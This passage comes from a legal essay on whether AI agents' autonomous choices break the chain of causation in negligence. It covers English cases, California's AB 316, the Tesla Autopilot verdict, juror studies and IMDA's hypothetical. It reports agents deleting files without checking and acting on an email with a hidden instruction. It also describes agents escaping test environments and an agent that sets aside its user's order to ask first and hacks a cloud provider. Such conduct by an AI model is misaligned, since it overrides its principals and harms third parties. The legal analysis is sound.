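Lord Hoffmann reasoned that whether someone caused a harm depends on the rule that makes them responsible for it. Parliament had created a strict offence to keep rivers clean, so the rule covered pollution that a stranger had helped to bring about. The company would escape liability only if the stranger's act was extraordinary, as a terrorist attack would be. Vandalism was "a normal and familiar fact of life", and it did not matter whether the company could have foreseen it at that yard.

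However, whoever opened the tap probably did so on purpose, knowing that oil would come out, and English criminal law normally treats such an act as the sole legal cause. The House of Lords limited *Empress* in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), after lower courts had relied on it in cases about drug suppliers. Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin for a man who injected himself and died. The House quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because the man's decision was free, deliberate and informed. It said that *Empress* had not laid down general rules about causation in criminal law.

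A recent case shows that a decision may need little information to count as informed. In *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026), the prosecution alleged that Field gave Peter Farquhar whisky, intending him to die. The Court of Appeal held that any such hidden intention did not make Farquhar's decision to drink uninformed, since he knew what he was drinking. It quashed Field's murder conviction, partly because the judge had misdirected the jury on this point, and ordered a retrial. The Supreme Court has since unanimously dismissed the prosecution's appeal, according to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*.

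Civil courts are more willing to hold a defendant liable for the result of another person's free decision if the defendant had a duty to guard against that decision. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (2000), police officers knew that a prisoner might try to kill himself but left open a hatch in his cell door, which he used to hang himself. The police argued that his deliberate act broke the chain of causation. The House of Lords disagreed, because a duty to prevent suicide would be worthless if suicide always ended liability for breaching it. It halved the damages because the prisoner was partly responsible.

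"Breaking the chain" is less mechanical than this account suggests. *The dustbin of history* (Plaxton, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court of Canada dropped the term "legal causation" from negligence law in October 2026 because only factual causation is a strictly causal question. The rest of the inquiry is a judgment about whether the defendant should be responsible. English judges still use the older language, but Lord Hoffmann and the judges in *Reeves* reasoned in much the same way.

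### The Taskforce's view of agents acting on their own

The Taskforce expects the ordinary test of factual cause to work in most AI cases. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* (2026) reports that the Taskforce suggests running simulations to see what would have happened with different inputs or safeguards. Suppose the sister's experts ran the agent on a copy of the laptop, 100 times without a confirmation step and 100 times with one, and it deleted the videos 60 times without the step and 5 times with it. If the step never caused a deletion itself, it would have prevented 55 of the 60 losses, so its absence probably caused hers. If the agent still deleted the videos 40 times with the step, the step would have prevented only a third of the losses, so she would fail the ordinary test. Judges are wary of deciding what happened on one occasion from statistics alone, but rerunning an agent is much easier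 than recreating a physical accident such as a shipwreck.

If evidence is missing because a company kept no record of what its agent did, the Taskforce thinks a court could draw inferences against the company. The Taskforce also discusses cases in which several careless parties together caused damage that none would have caused alone. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe the Taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and one by AI, that discharge equal amounts into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold.

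On intervening acts, the Taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, unless "acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes this passage and the factors the Taskforce then lists: what the AI can and can't do, how much autonomy it has, and how much supervision somebody exercised or should have exercised. Pinsent Masons conclude that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable.

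"Highly likely" needs qualifying, because a defendant who owed no duty, or who took reasonable care, is not liable in negligence however foreseeable the agent's act was. The Taskforce also thinks that companies which train general-purpose models are unlikely to owe a duty for harm from "unforeseeable or insufficiently tested" uses, in A&O Shearman's paraphrase. This probably refers to customers who put a model to a new use without checking that it works, since otherwise a company could avoid a duty by not testing its own model.

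The company that turns a model into a laptop assistant is more exposed to liability, because it chose how the model would be used. The Taskforce adds that a company may be more likely to have taken on a duty if it has already sent out updates to deal with risks. A&O Shearman see an obvious risk that this would discourage safety updates, but expect companies to worry more that withholding them would be careless. Makers of AI agents update them constantly, so the Taskforce's point could apply to nearly all of these companies.

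According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce also acknowledges that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless tort law develops. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that more autonomy makes liability more likely. Perhaps autonomy strengthens the argument that somebody should have supervised the agent, but only while somebody could have known what to look for.

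### Misuse by other people

The Taskforce takes the opposite view of misuse. A knife manufacturer knows that criminals may use its knives, but is not generally liable when one of them stabs someone, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that AI developers and deployers would similarly be unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse. There are exceptions if the AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or if the defendant could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general-purpose the AI, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for an exception to apply.

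A company might also be responsible for creating a "source of danger". The classic example is *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), which Lord Reid cited in *Dorset Yacht*. A driver left a horse-drawn van unattended in a busy street, a boy threw a stone, and the horses bolted. A police constable was injured while stopping them and won his claim. The boy's act did not break the chain, because leaving the horses there was dangerous precisely because someone might do this kind of mischief.

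The Taskforce considers it "not impossible" that a court would apply this idea to a developer that knowingly released a harmful system without safeguards, but expects such cases to be rare. A&O Shearman agree that they will be rare, but doubt the comparison with knives because misuse of an AI model could do far more widespread damage. They also cite *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal let a claim proceed against a company involved in selling a ship for scrap, deciding only that the claim was arguable. The company allegedly knew that the ship would probably go to Bangladesh, where shipbreaking yards had dangerous working practices.

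A knife manufacturer cannot control a knife once it is sold, but a company that runs an agent's model on its own servers can often watch for misuse and cut off an account. The Taskforce's exception for preventable misuse could therefore cover many commercial agents, though it would rarely cover software like OpenClaw, which people download and run themselves.

The line between misuse and autonomous action is also unclear. Suppose a company lets an agent read incoming emails, and a thief sends one containing a hidden instruction to forward customer records. The thief has misused the agent, but the agent has also failed to distinguish an email from an order. If the company knew of this weakness, its duty of care arguably included guarding against planted instructions, just as the duty in *Reeves* included guarding against suicide. The thief's decision would then be a poor reason to release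 the company from liability.

### Is an agent's choice more like a person's or a horse's?

The Taskforce's January draft recognised that AI outputs do not fit the usual categories of intervening act, which are the acts of other people and natural events such as storms. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers agreed in its response, *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). It warned against treating a system that learns new ways of behaving as a new cause, because this could leave injured people with nobody to sue. The problem is real, although the association has an interest in the answer because it represents claimants' lawyers.

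When a person's free decision breaks the chain, the claimant can usually sue that person instead. Mrs Lamb, for example, could in theory have sued the squatters. Nobody can sue an AI agent, so if its choice broke the chain, nobody would be liable for the harm.

A company sells an agent because it can make choices that the user hasn't spelled out. Some of those choices will be bad, and this is a risk of the product, just as bolting is a risk of leaving horses in the street. The dispute in *Haynes* was about the boy and the constable, and the court treated the bolting as part of the danger that the driver had created. Horses also make decisions of a sort, and can surprise people who know them well. On this view, when an agent chooses badly, a risk that the defendant created has come about.

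The argument for treating an agent's choice as a new cause starts with the differences between an agent and a horse. Freshfields report that the Taskforce sees autonomous acts as closer in substance to human decisions. An agent can compare options, predict consequences and pick a plan that its developer never considered. If its choices resemble human ones, a court could apply Lord Reid's stricter test and release the defendant unless the harmful choice was very likely, which most wouldn't be. But the Taskforce's exception for unforeseeable acts is closer to Lord Reid's test for inanimate links, so it protects defendants less than the stricter test would.

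How much this matters depends on whose position a court considers. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes something valuable once in every 10,000 tasks. The owner of one laptop could reasonably think such a deletion unlikely, but a company whose customers give the agent a million tasks a day should expect about 100 every day. Lord Reid remarked that somebody must win the lottery even though no ticket holder can expect to. The company is more like the organiser, who knows that someone will win but not who. *Dorset Yacht* gives some support for considering the company's position, because Lord Reid asked what the officers should have seen as likely. Even under the stricter test, a court might therefore find that the agent's choice breaks the chain of causation for the customer but not for the company.

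Claimants would have to be careful with this argument, since almost any error becomes likely if enough people use the product. It would work better for an error that the company could have made less frequent at little expense than for a one-off that no reasonable care would have prevented, but that distinction concerns breach rather than causation.

The argument that a defendant bears the risk of an agent's choice is more convincing when the defendant chose to give the agent the freedom to make it. It is weaker against a company further up the supply chain. If a developer licenses its model to a firm that adds deletion tools and removes the confirmation step, the developer has a good argument that the firm's decision was the intervening act. A court could judge that human decision by the existing rules, without deciding how to classify an agent's choice.

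### A reasonable reading of an open instruction

In *The Oropesa*, the captain's decision did not break the chain of causation because it was a reasonable response to his situation. By the same reasoning, if deleting large, unused files was a reasonable response to "free up space", the deletion does not break the chain either. A company that defends its agent's reading of the instruction as reasonable therefore undermines its own argument that the reading was an intervening act.

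The company could instead argue that the agent's reading was absurd. An absurd reading sounds more like Lord Wright's unwarrantable new cause, but it also suggests that the company sold a bad product. The tests in the older cases may then produce different results. At PocketOS, the agent deleted a volume without checking what was on it. A person who did that would be acting unreasonably, and under *The Oropesa* unreasonable conduct favours a break in the chain. *Empress* would require a court to decide whether the behaviour was extraordinary, and after the earlier complaints about Cursor it is hard to say that it was. A court would probably prefer the approach in *Empress* or *Reeves* if the claim was that somebody had failed to guard against this kind of error.

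If a careful human assistant would have read the instructions the same way and deleted the videos too, the company could also argue that it took enough care in building the agent. Without a breach, it would not be liable. If that argument succeeded and there was no strict liability for pure software, the sister would bear the loss herself, even though nothing had broken the chain of causation. According to the Law Gazette, Lavy acknowledged that people had asked the Taskforce about harm that occurs even though somebody's decision to use AI was reasonable.

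The sister's claim against the laptop's owner works in much the same way. She would have to show that it was careless to let an agent run on a laptop holding her only copies without setting a limit or making a backup. If that was careless, the reason is that the agent might delete them, so the owner could hardly rely on the deletion as an unexpected new cause.

The company could also argue that the owner broke the chain, since the owner is a person and typed the instruction. But Kennedy's victim made an informed decision to inject heroin, and typing "free up space" is not an informed decision to delete the sister's recordings. It would be different if the agent had listed the folder, warned that deletion was permanent, and waited for the owner to approve. In *Agents of Chaos*, Natalie Shapira approved the email reset after such a warning, and her choice looks much more like an intervening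 act than anything Ash decided by itself.

Approval prompts could therefore protect companies as well as users, which gives companies a reason to add many of them. A court should be sceptical of an approval if the prompt was the fortieth that morning, or if it showed 400 file names and a single button. Under *Field*, a user may be able to make an informed decision without knowing much about the surrounding circumstances, but they do need to know what they are doing. Somebody who clicks "approve" without understanding that the files can't be recovered has arguably not decided to delete them.

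Courts can also divide a loss between claimant and defendant. Pinsent Masons quote the Taskforce's view that contributory negligence can reduce a claimant's damages for AI harm but never reduce them to nothing. The Taskforce's examples include a user who ignores warnings or fails to step in when errors first appear. If the owner sued over their own lost files, a court could reduce their damages because of the careless instruction.

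The sister gave no instruction and saw no warning, so the owner's carelessness would not reduce her damages. If both the company and the owner had been careless and the chain of causation was unbroken for both, she could recover the whole sum from either. The one who paid could then ask a court to make the other contribute under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

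## California's ban on the defence that an AI acted on its own

English judges would have to use older cases about people to decide whether an agent's choice can release a careless company from liability. California has partly answered the question by statute. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, quotes her on chatbots that had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide". The Act's wording is much broader and covers an agent that deletes files.

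The rule is now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, and it applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. In the laptop task, it covers the company behind the language model, the company that sells the assistant, and the owner who typed "free up space". When Krell introduced the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) in January 2025, the text did not mention modifying. Adding "modified" makes it harder for a firm that adapts somebody else's model to claim that the ban doesn't apply to it.

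A company that was not involved with the AI can still argue that the AI caused the harm. Railway stored PocketOS's database but had not built, modified or used the agent that deleted the data. If a rental firm sued Railway in California, Railway could probably argue that a "rogue customer AI" was the cause. That seems right, since the agent was as much an outsider to Railway as a human intruder would have been.

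### What a defendant can still argue

The Act creates no new liability, so the claimant still has to prove negligence or another claim under existing law. Defendants can still use "any other affirmative defense", meaning a defence that they must raise and prove, and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The original bill had no clause preserving these defences and evidence. Senate amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified which ones would remain available, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

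Suppose the sister sues the company that sells the laptop assistant. The table gives some arguments it might try.

| The company's argument | Does the Act bar it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decided by itself to delete the videos, so the company did not cause the loss | Yes | This is the defence that the Act abolishes |
| Nobody could have foreseen that the agent would treat old videos as waste | No | It concerns foreseeability |
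| The disk was failing and would have lost the videos anyway | No | It concerns causation |
| The owner should have set a limit or made a backup | No | It concerns another person's fault |
| The company tested the agent as carefully as anyone could | No | It denies carelessness |

The first two arguments rely on nearly the same evidence. To show that the deletion was unforeseeable, the company would call an engineer to testify that nobody had written a rule about old videos, that the agent had made its own plan after looking at the folder sizes, and that it had never done this in testing. Before 2026, the company's lawyer could have used the same testimony to argue that the agent was the real cause, but now has to argue that the company could not have foreseen the deletion.

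The choice of ending matters most when the company knew of the risk. A company that had given a warning like Anthropic's at Cowork's launch would struggle to argue that such a deletion was unforeseeable. In California, the Act also bars it from arguing instead that an agent's decision is like another person's, which can end liability even when it was foreseeable.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Its scope will depend on the word "autonomously", which the Act does not define. The Act probably bars defendants only from blaming the agent as a separate wrongdoer. A judge could also read it as barring every argument that relies on the agent's unpredictability, but that would leave little of the clause that preserves evidence about foreseeability. Many courts would have rejected the separate-wrongdoer argument anyway, because American law generally treats a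 computer program as an instrument of the people who use it. The Act saves claimants the cost of contesting that argument and keeps it from juries, who might find it persuasive.

Defendants can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm. This defence helps users more than companies, because companies see errors across many customers and so can foresee more of them. That is reasonable if the sister sues only the owner. If she sues both the owner and the company, each can still blame the other but not the agent.

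### Superseding cause in American law

Section 34 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010) covers superseding cause, the American counterpart of the intervening act. Under this section, when an independent act or a force of nature helps to cause the harm, a defendant is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made its conduct wrongful.

The Restatement illustrates this idea of risk with a hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a friend's nine-year-old daughter. She drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. The hunter was careless because the girl might have shot somebody. He is not liable for the broken toe, which has nothing to do with that danger. If she had fired the gun, her act would not have relieved him of liability, because the risk that she would fire it was what made handing it over careless.

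For an AI agent, a court would therefore have to start with what the company did wrong. If the company released an agent that deletes files without asking, the loss of someone's files results from that risk, however independently the agent chose which files to delete. If the company's only mistake was to store customers' passwords badly, the loss is unrelated to that mistake, again regardless of the agent's autonomy.

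Not every state follows section 34 closely. California's standard jury instruction on superseding cause requires the defendant to prove, among other things, that a third party's conduct was highly unusual or extraordinary and that the defendant had no reason to expect it. The new Act still allows this defence when the third party is human. A model developer could raise it if a firm bought its model and then removed every safeguard.

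American courts also need the doctrine of superseding cause less than they used to. Under the old rules, a defendant who had been slightly careless might have to pay for everything, while any carelessness by the claimant, however slight, barred recovery. Courts could spare a minor wrongdoer by declaring someone else's act the superseding cause. Nearly every state now lets juries divide fault by percentage, so a jury can assign that defendant 10% instead. According to the Restatement's comments, this weakens the case for releasing a careless defendant merely because someone else was careless later.

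Dividing fault by percentage can't entirely replace the doctrine, because only people and organisations can be at fault. A jury can't assign 40% of the fault to an AI agent any more than it can to a storm. Any share jurors would like to give the agent has to go to the people or organisations involved with it, or the victim has to bear that part of the loss.

### The jury's verdict in Benavides v Tesla

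In a Florida case, a jury divided fault between a careless driver and the maker of partly automated software. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that can steer and control speed but requires the driver to pay attention. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), he dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and Dillon Angulo were standing beside it. She died, and he was severely injured.

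CBT News reported in *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash* that Tesla blamed the crash on the driver's negligence, not a defect in the car. Tesla stressed that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The claimants said that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and had done too little to keep them watching. If they were right, section 34 would do little to help Tesla, because one of the main risks of a system that seems able to drive is that the driver stops watching.

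In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It could divide responsibility between McGee and Tesla, whereas an all-or-nothing rule might have made it choose one of them. The first column below is Tesla's share divided by 0.33.

| | Whole loss (approximate) | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Compensation in total | $129 million | $42.6 million |
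| Punitive damages | | $200 million |
| Total | | $242.6 million |

The jury held Tesla responsible for a third of the victims' loss. McGee had settled separately, and Florida law did not make Tesla pay his share. But juries award punitive damages to punish a defendant's own conduct, so Tesla owes the full $200 million. In total, it owes nearly twice the victims' estimated loss.

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict. She refused in February 2026 and said the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Several groups, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July. A coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objected to the punitive damages and to any duty to fit cars with features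 that are not industry standard. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment or, failing that, limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as Electrek reports in *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The limit would reduce the punitive damages only if the court applied it to Tesla's share of the compensation, since three times the full $129 million is far more than the $200 million awarded in punitive damages. Applied to Tesla's share, it would cut the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

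The case is an imperfect guide to AI agents, because McGee had not given Autopilot an ambiguous instruction and the surprising behaviour was his own. But the jury made Tesla pay even though it thought McGee was mostly to blame. Somebody who types an ordinary request has done much less wrong than McGee, so a jury that took the same approach to a defective laptop assistant would presumably assign its maker a larger share of the blame than Tesla received.

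### Unpredictability as an excuse or as the risk

Legal scholars have disagreed for years about whether an AI's unpredictability should help its makers avoid liability. Matthew Scherer suggested in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) that a court might treat what a learning system experiences after leaving its designers as a superseding cause. He worried that this could leave victims without compensation.

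Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, think the danger is greater now that agents make their own plans. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted work while collecting material. The user gave a lawful instruction and did not know about the copying. The developer can say that it sold a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that autonomy "becomes a shield" for everyone involved, because it obscures what each party foresaw and intended.

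Other writers treat the agent's behaviour as part of what the company made. Markus Brinsa, a commentator on AI and business, writes in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026) that "autonomy is itself an engineered condition", because someone chose the model, connected its tools and decided when it needed approval. American law already takes a similar approach to harm caused by animals. An animal can't be a defendant, so the victim sues its owner or keeper, and the keeper of a wild animal is often liable even if they weren't careless.

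Section 34 supports the second view in most negligence cases, because the agent's unpredictability is usually what makes releasing it careless. If releasing the agent was not careless, the company does not need to argue that there was a superseding cause.

Scherer's version also depends on the system learning after its release. An agent built on a language model usually gets its general behaviour from training that its developer controlled. It may read different files on each laptop, but its tendency to delete large, old folders was probably there when it shipped. An OpenClaw agent that rewrites its own personality file is closer to what Scherer had in mind, although somebody still decided to let it do so.

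An AI's autonomy is a stronger defence in other areas of law. Mukherjee and Chang's example concerns copyright, where direct liability in America requires a voluntary act of copying, which is hard to find in a request for a market report. Negligence requires only a failure to take care.

They propose that courts use an agent's observable features as evidence about the people behind it. Its pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. A court would then trace the harm back through a diagram of the people, companies and programs involved. If the laptop agent's log contained a prediction that the deletion would be permanent, this could count as evidence of foresight and so weaken the defence that California has kept.

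This approach carries a risk, though, because a company whose agent records the dangers it detects would give claimants better evidence than one whose agent records nothing. To avoid rewarding the worse product, courts would have to give enough credit for the warning or assign enough blame for a missing log.

### How people attribute causation to an AI

In America, juries usually decide such questions, so ordinary people's ideas about causation matter. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies that tested these ideas with about 690 British and American participants. Each participant read a short story in which a user and an AI contributed to the hacking of bank accounts, then rated both from 0 to 100 for causation, blame and foresight.

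In the first study, a user told an AI to make money, and it did so by hacking accounts. The 50 participants gave the AI an average causation rating of 80.4 and the user 42.2. They also rated the AI as better able to foresee the result, at 67.9 to the user's 38.1.

The second study varied how much the user had specified.

| What the user and the AI decided | Causation: AI | Causation: user |
|---|---|---|
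| The user chose both the goal and the hacking | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| The user chose the goal and the AI chose the hacking | 79.5 | 50.9 |
| The AI chose both | 78.1 | 48.0 |

Most of the change came when the AI chose the method. Letting it also choose the goal made no significant difference. This suggests that jurors may see an agent that filled a gap in an instruction as nearly as independent as one that ignored its user. However, nobody could reasonably read "make money" as permission to rob banks, and people might hold the user more responsible when the agent's reading was reasonable, as with the deleted videos.

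Participants gave humans higher causation ratings than AIs for doing the same thing. When an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack the accounts, the person scored about 92, compared with 79.5 for the AI when the roles were reversed.

The fourth study is the most useful for lawsuits because it added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the company had skipped security tests that could have revealed the problem, and the user had left the AI unsupervised. Participants rated the company about as causal as the AI, with no significant difference. The AI's ratings hardly changed from the earlier study, but the user's fell significantly, even though the user had done an additional thing wrong in this version. A user's lawyer would therefore want the developer to be a defendant too.

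Carro and Lagnado's fifth study also changed how the software was described, splitting the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had set only the goal, the split halved the user's causation score, from 50.9 to 25.0. The tool scored 78.4 and the model 68.7. If jurors react in the same way, a user could benefit from having an expert explain every component, and the company that supplies the tools may face a greater risk of liability than the company that trains the model.

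The participants answered questions alone for about a pound, with no evidence to weigh, no judge's instructions and no other jurors to persuade. They could also give everyone high scores, whereas a jury's percentages must add up to 100. The study doesn't show where jurors would put the AI's share if the verdict form listed only the company and the user.

It does suggest a limit to what California's Act can achieve, because many jurors will blame the AI without prompting, even if a judge stops a lawyer from doing so. The high ratings for the developer are more encouraging for claimants, since participants who saw the AI as a major cause still saw the company as one too.

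### The FTC chairman's hammer

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's consumer protection agency, also rejects the idea that agents act on their own. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he was asked about an OpenAI agent that had reportedly hacked an Australian government health website. He said he would keep resisting talk of agents that "break loose" or have desires of their own. In many such cases, he said, the audit trails show that "they were instructed to go do things and they did it". *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (Bolt, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the man "who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences.

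These were spoken remarks, not an FTC rule, and Brinsa notes that liability would still depend on the facts of each case and on causation. But they reflect a wider change at the agency. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that the FTC opened an investigation within days into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The investigation reportedly covers their safety controls and incidents in which agents escaped test environments. Ferguson said existing law should be tried before anyone writes new law.

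The hammer is a poor comparison for an agent with an open instruction, because a hammer does not choose what to hit. An audit trail can show that the owner typed "free up space" and that the assistant had permission to delete files, but neither means that anyone told it to delete the videos. The comparison also implies that the user is responsible, when the company that designed the agent may have had a much better chance of preventing the damage.

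Ferguson had earlier been more cautious about holding companies liable. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. According to Brinsa, he argued that the provider of a tool with lawful uses is responsible for a customer's deception only if it knows or has reason to know that the customer will use the tool to break the law. The FTC cancelled its order against Rytr in December 2025. That test works when a customer intends to deceive, but the laptop's owner had no unlawful plan for the company to know about.

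Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that AI agents do not act independently of their creators, but that hacking laws are badly suited to agents. The main federal hacking statute covers only intentional access to a computer. If a user asks an agent to find some data and it breaks into a website to get it, there may be no one who intended the break-in for prosecutors to charge.

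## How specific foresight must be, from Singapore's hypothetical to the 2026 security tests

In May 2026, IMDA's working group built its main hypothetical around an agent that unexpectedly breaks into a computer to fulfil a user's harmless request. Two months later, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. In a negligence claim over either kind of event, the outcome would depend heavily on how precisely the defendant had to foresee the harm.

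### Alice's midnight booking

In the hypothetical, Alice uses a personal assistant that Company Y sells to the public. Y's terms allow everyday tasks such as restaurant bookings and forbid illegal ones. They also warn that the agent may act unexpectedly and that users remain responsible for what it does. Alice keeps her phone number and card details in a document stored with Z, a cloud provider, and lets the agent open it. With every new task, she tells the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact.

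One day Alice asks the agent to sign up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance then, so the agent can't open the document. It breaks into Z's servers to get the document, despite Z's industry-standard security. The break-in prolongs the outage and costs Z money. It also exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. According to the agent's recorded reasoning, it regarded the break-in as high-impact and would normally have asked, but Alice was asleep and the class might fill up.

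The working group agreed that everyone involved in supplying or using the agent could foresee that carelessness might harm Z or its customers. It was less sure that they all owed a duty of care, because Y had no relationship with people who stored files with Z. Some members thought Y's control over the agent might create a relationship close enough for a duty, since a company that decides how an agent behaves should have the agent's likely victims in mind.

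To judge whether anyone had been careless, the group considered what each party controlled.

| Party | Care it could have taken | What it could say in its defence |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and disclose its remaining weaknesses | Nobody can anticipate every use of a general-purpose model |
| Tooling provider | Block websites known to be harmful | The tool worked properly and carried out the actions the model chose |
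| Company Y | Test whether the agent follows instructions and avoids illegal acts, and give users a way to oversee it | It did this, and warned Alice that the agent might act unexpectedly |
| Alice | Tell the agent to ask first, and watch it work | She told it to ask, and constant watching is too much to expect |
| Z | Protect its service against agents in particular | Its security met the industry standard |

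The group suggested judging Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user", and by that standard she did well. Y's warning is a weaker defence against Z and its customers than against Alice, because they never agreed to Y's terms.

On causation, the agent's record suggests that it considered Alice's instruction and set it aside. If so, better wording would probably have made no difference. But such a record is weak evidence, and the claimants would still have to separate Alice's part in the outcome from Y's and the model developer's.

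The last obstacle was remoteness, the rule that the kind of harm must have been foreseeable. The group thought it arguable that breaking into a server was an abnormal escalation for a booking assistant. It also accepted that the break-in could have happened even if everyone had taken reasonable care, because safeguards on general-purpose agents have limits. In that case Z and its customers would have no negligence claim.

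### The same night without the instruction to ask

In IMDA's hypothetical, the agent disobeyed Alice. If she had only asked it to book the class, it would not have disobeyed her, but a break-in would still be hard to call a reasonable interpretation of her request. A milder act would fit the category better, such as requesting the document repeatedly until Z's service came back. The repeated requests might prolong the outage, but retrying is a sensible way to book a popular class, and nobody would have thought of harm to Z.

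Leaving out the instruction exposes Alice to more criticism, but probably not to liability. Few non-technical users would attach a safety instruction to a class booking. In the original case, she gave the instruction and the agent broke in anyway, which suggests that omitting it made no difference. But one run proves little, so experts would have to rerun the task with and without the instruction to see whether it has an effect.

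The claim against Y and the model developer becomes harder. If an agent ignores a clear instruction, that is good evidence of a fault in the product. Without that evidence, the claimants would have to show that the agent should have stopped or asked without being told to. They could argue that a careful company would not rely on its customers to state restrictions, because users often leave them out and agents in Huang and colleagues' tests rarely respected restrictions nobody had mentioned.

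Z's loss from the break-in is the same in both versions. The remoteness question is also the same, because whether a break-in at Z was a foreseeable kind of harm does not depend on whether Alice asked for a warning.

### The risk, the kind of harm and the manner

IMDA distinguishes three things a defendant might have foreseen. Foreseeing a risk of harm helps establish a duty of care. Foreseeing the type of harm determines which losses the claimant can recover. Foreseeing the particular way the harm came about generally doesn't matter.

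The rule about the type of harm comes from *The Wagon Mound* (1961), an Australian case that went to the Privy Council in London. A ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and it drifted to a wharf where men were welding. The wharf's manager made enquiries, concluded that the oil was safe, and let the welding continue. Hot metal later set fire to floating waste, which ignited the oil, and the wharf burned. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. The Privy Council held that they were not liable for the fire, even though they could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf, as it did.

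*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) shows why the exact manner of the harm need not be foreseeable. Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. Two boys took a lamp inside to explore. The lamp fell into the hole and caused an explosion that severely burned the younger boy, aged eight. The House of Lords held that he could recover damages because it was foreseeable that a child playing with a lamp would get burned, even though the explosion was not. Lord Reid reasoned that a known source of danger had caused the accident, and that the unforeseeable way it happened was no defence.

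That reasoning suits AI agents well, since their makers know that the agents are a source of danger without knowing what they will do. But judges have not always drawn the same line between the kind of harm and the manner in which it happens. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a worker knocked a cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. A splash might foreseeably have burned someone nearby. Instead, the cover reacted in the heat, and the liquid erupted a minute or two later and burned a man. The Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, and the man lost his case. If the judges had described the harm as burns from hot liquid, he might have won.

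The House of Lords described the foreseeable harm broadly in *Jolley v Sutton* (2000). A council had left a rotten boat beside some flats. Two teenage boys jacked it up to repair it, and it fell on one of them and paralysed him. The Court of Appeal thought the council could have foreseen only that children would climb on the boat and fall through the planks. The House of Lords thought it foreseeable that children would meddle with the boat and get hurt, and decided for the boy.

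A court could describe Z's loss in several ways too.

| Description of the harm | Foreseeable when Y sold the agent? |
|---|---|
| Somebody loses money | Yes, but this covers nearly every accident in business |
| An online service suffers disruption because of what the agent does there | Probably, because the agent works through such services |
| A company suffers a break-in | Debatable in May 2026 |
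| A booking agent breaks into a cloud provider that is closed for maintenance at midnight | No, but this describes the manner |

Z would argue for the second description and Y for the third or fourth. IMDA's own example suggests a broad description. A company that uses an agent to trade may not foresee that it will steal from other users' accounts, but can foresee that it will lose money somehow. IMDA concedes that type and method can be hard to tell apart. But "financial loss" seems too broad to be a useful type. If "property damage" had been specific enough in *The Wagon Mound*, the ship's operators would have been liable for the fire because fouling was foreseeable.

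The second description fits Z's longer outage, but the customers' loss is harder to fit. They lost money because strangers saw their documents, which is not much like a disrupted service. They would do better to argue that an agent trusted with personal data might foreseeably expose personal data, even if people expected the data to be its own user's.

### Can people foresee the unforeseeable?

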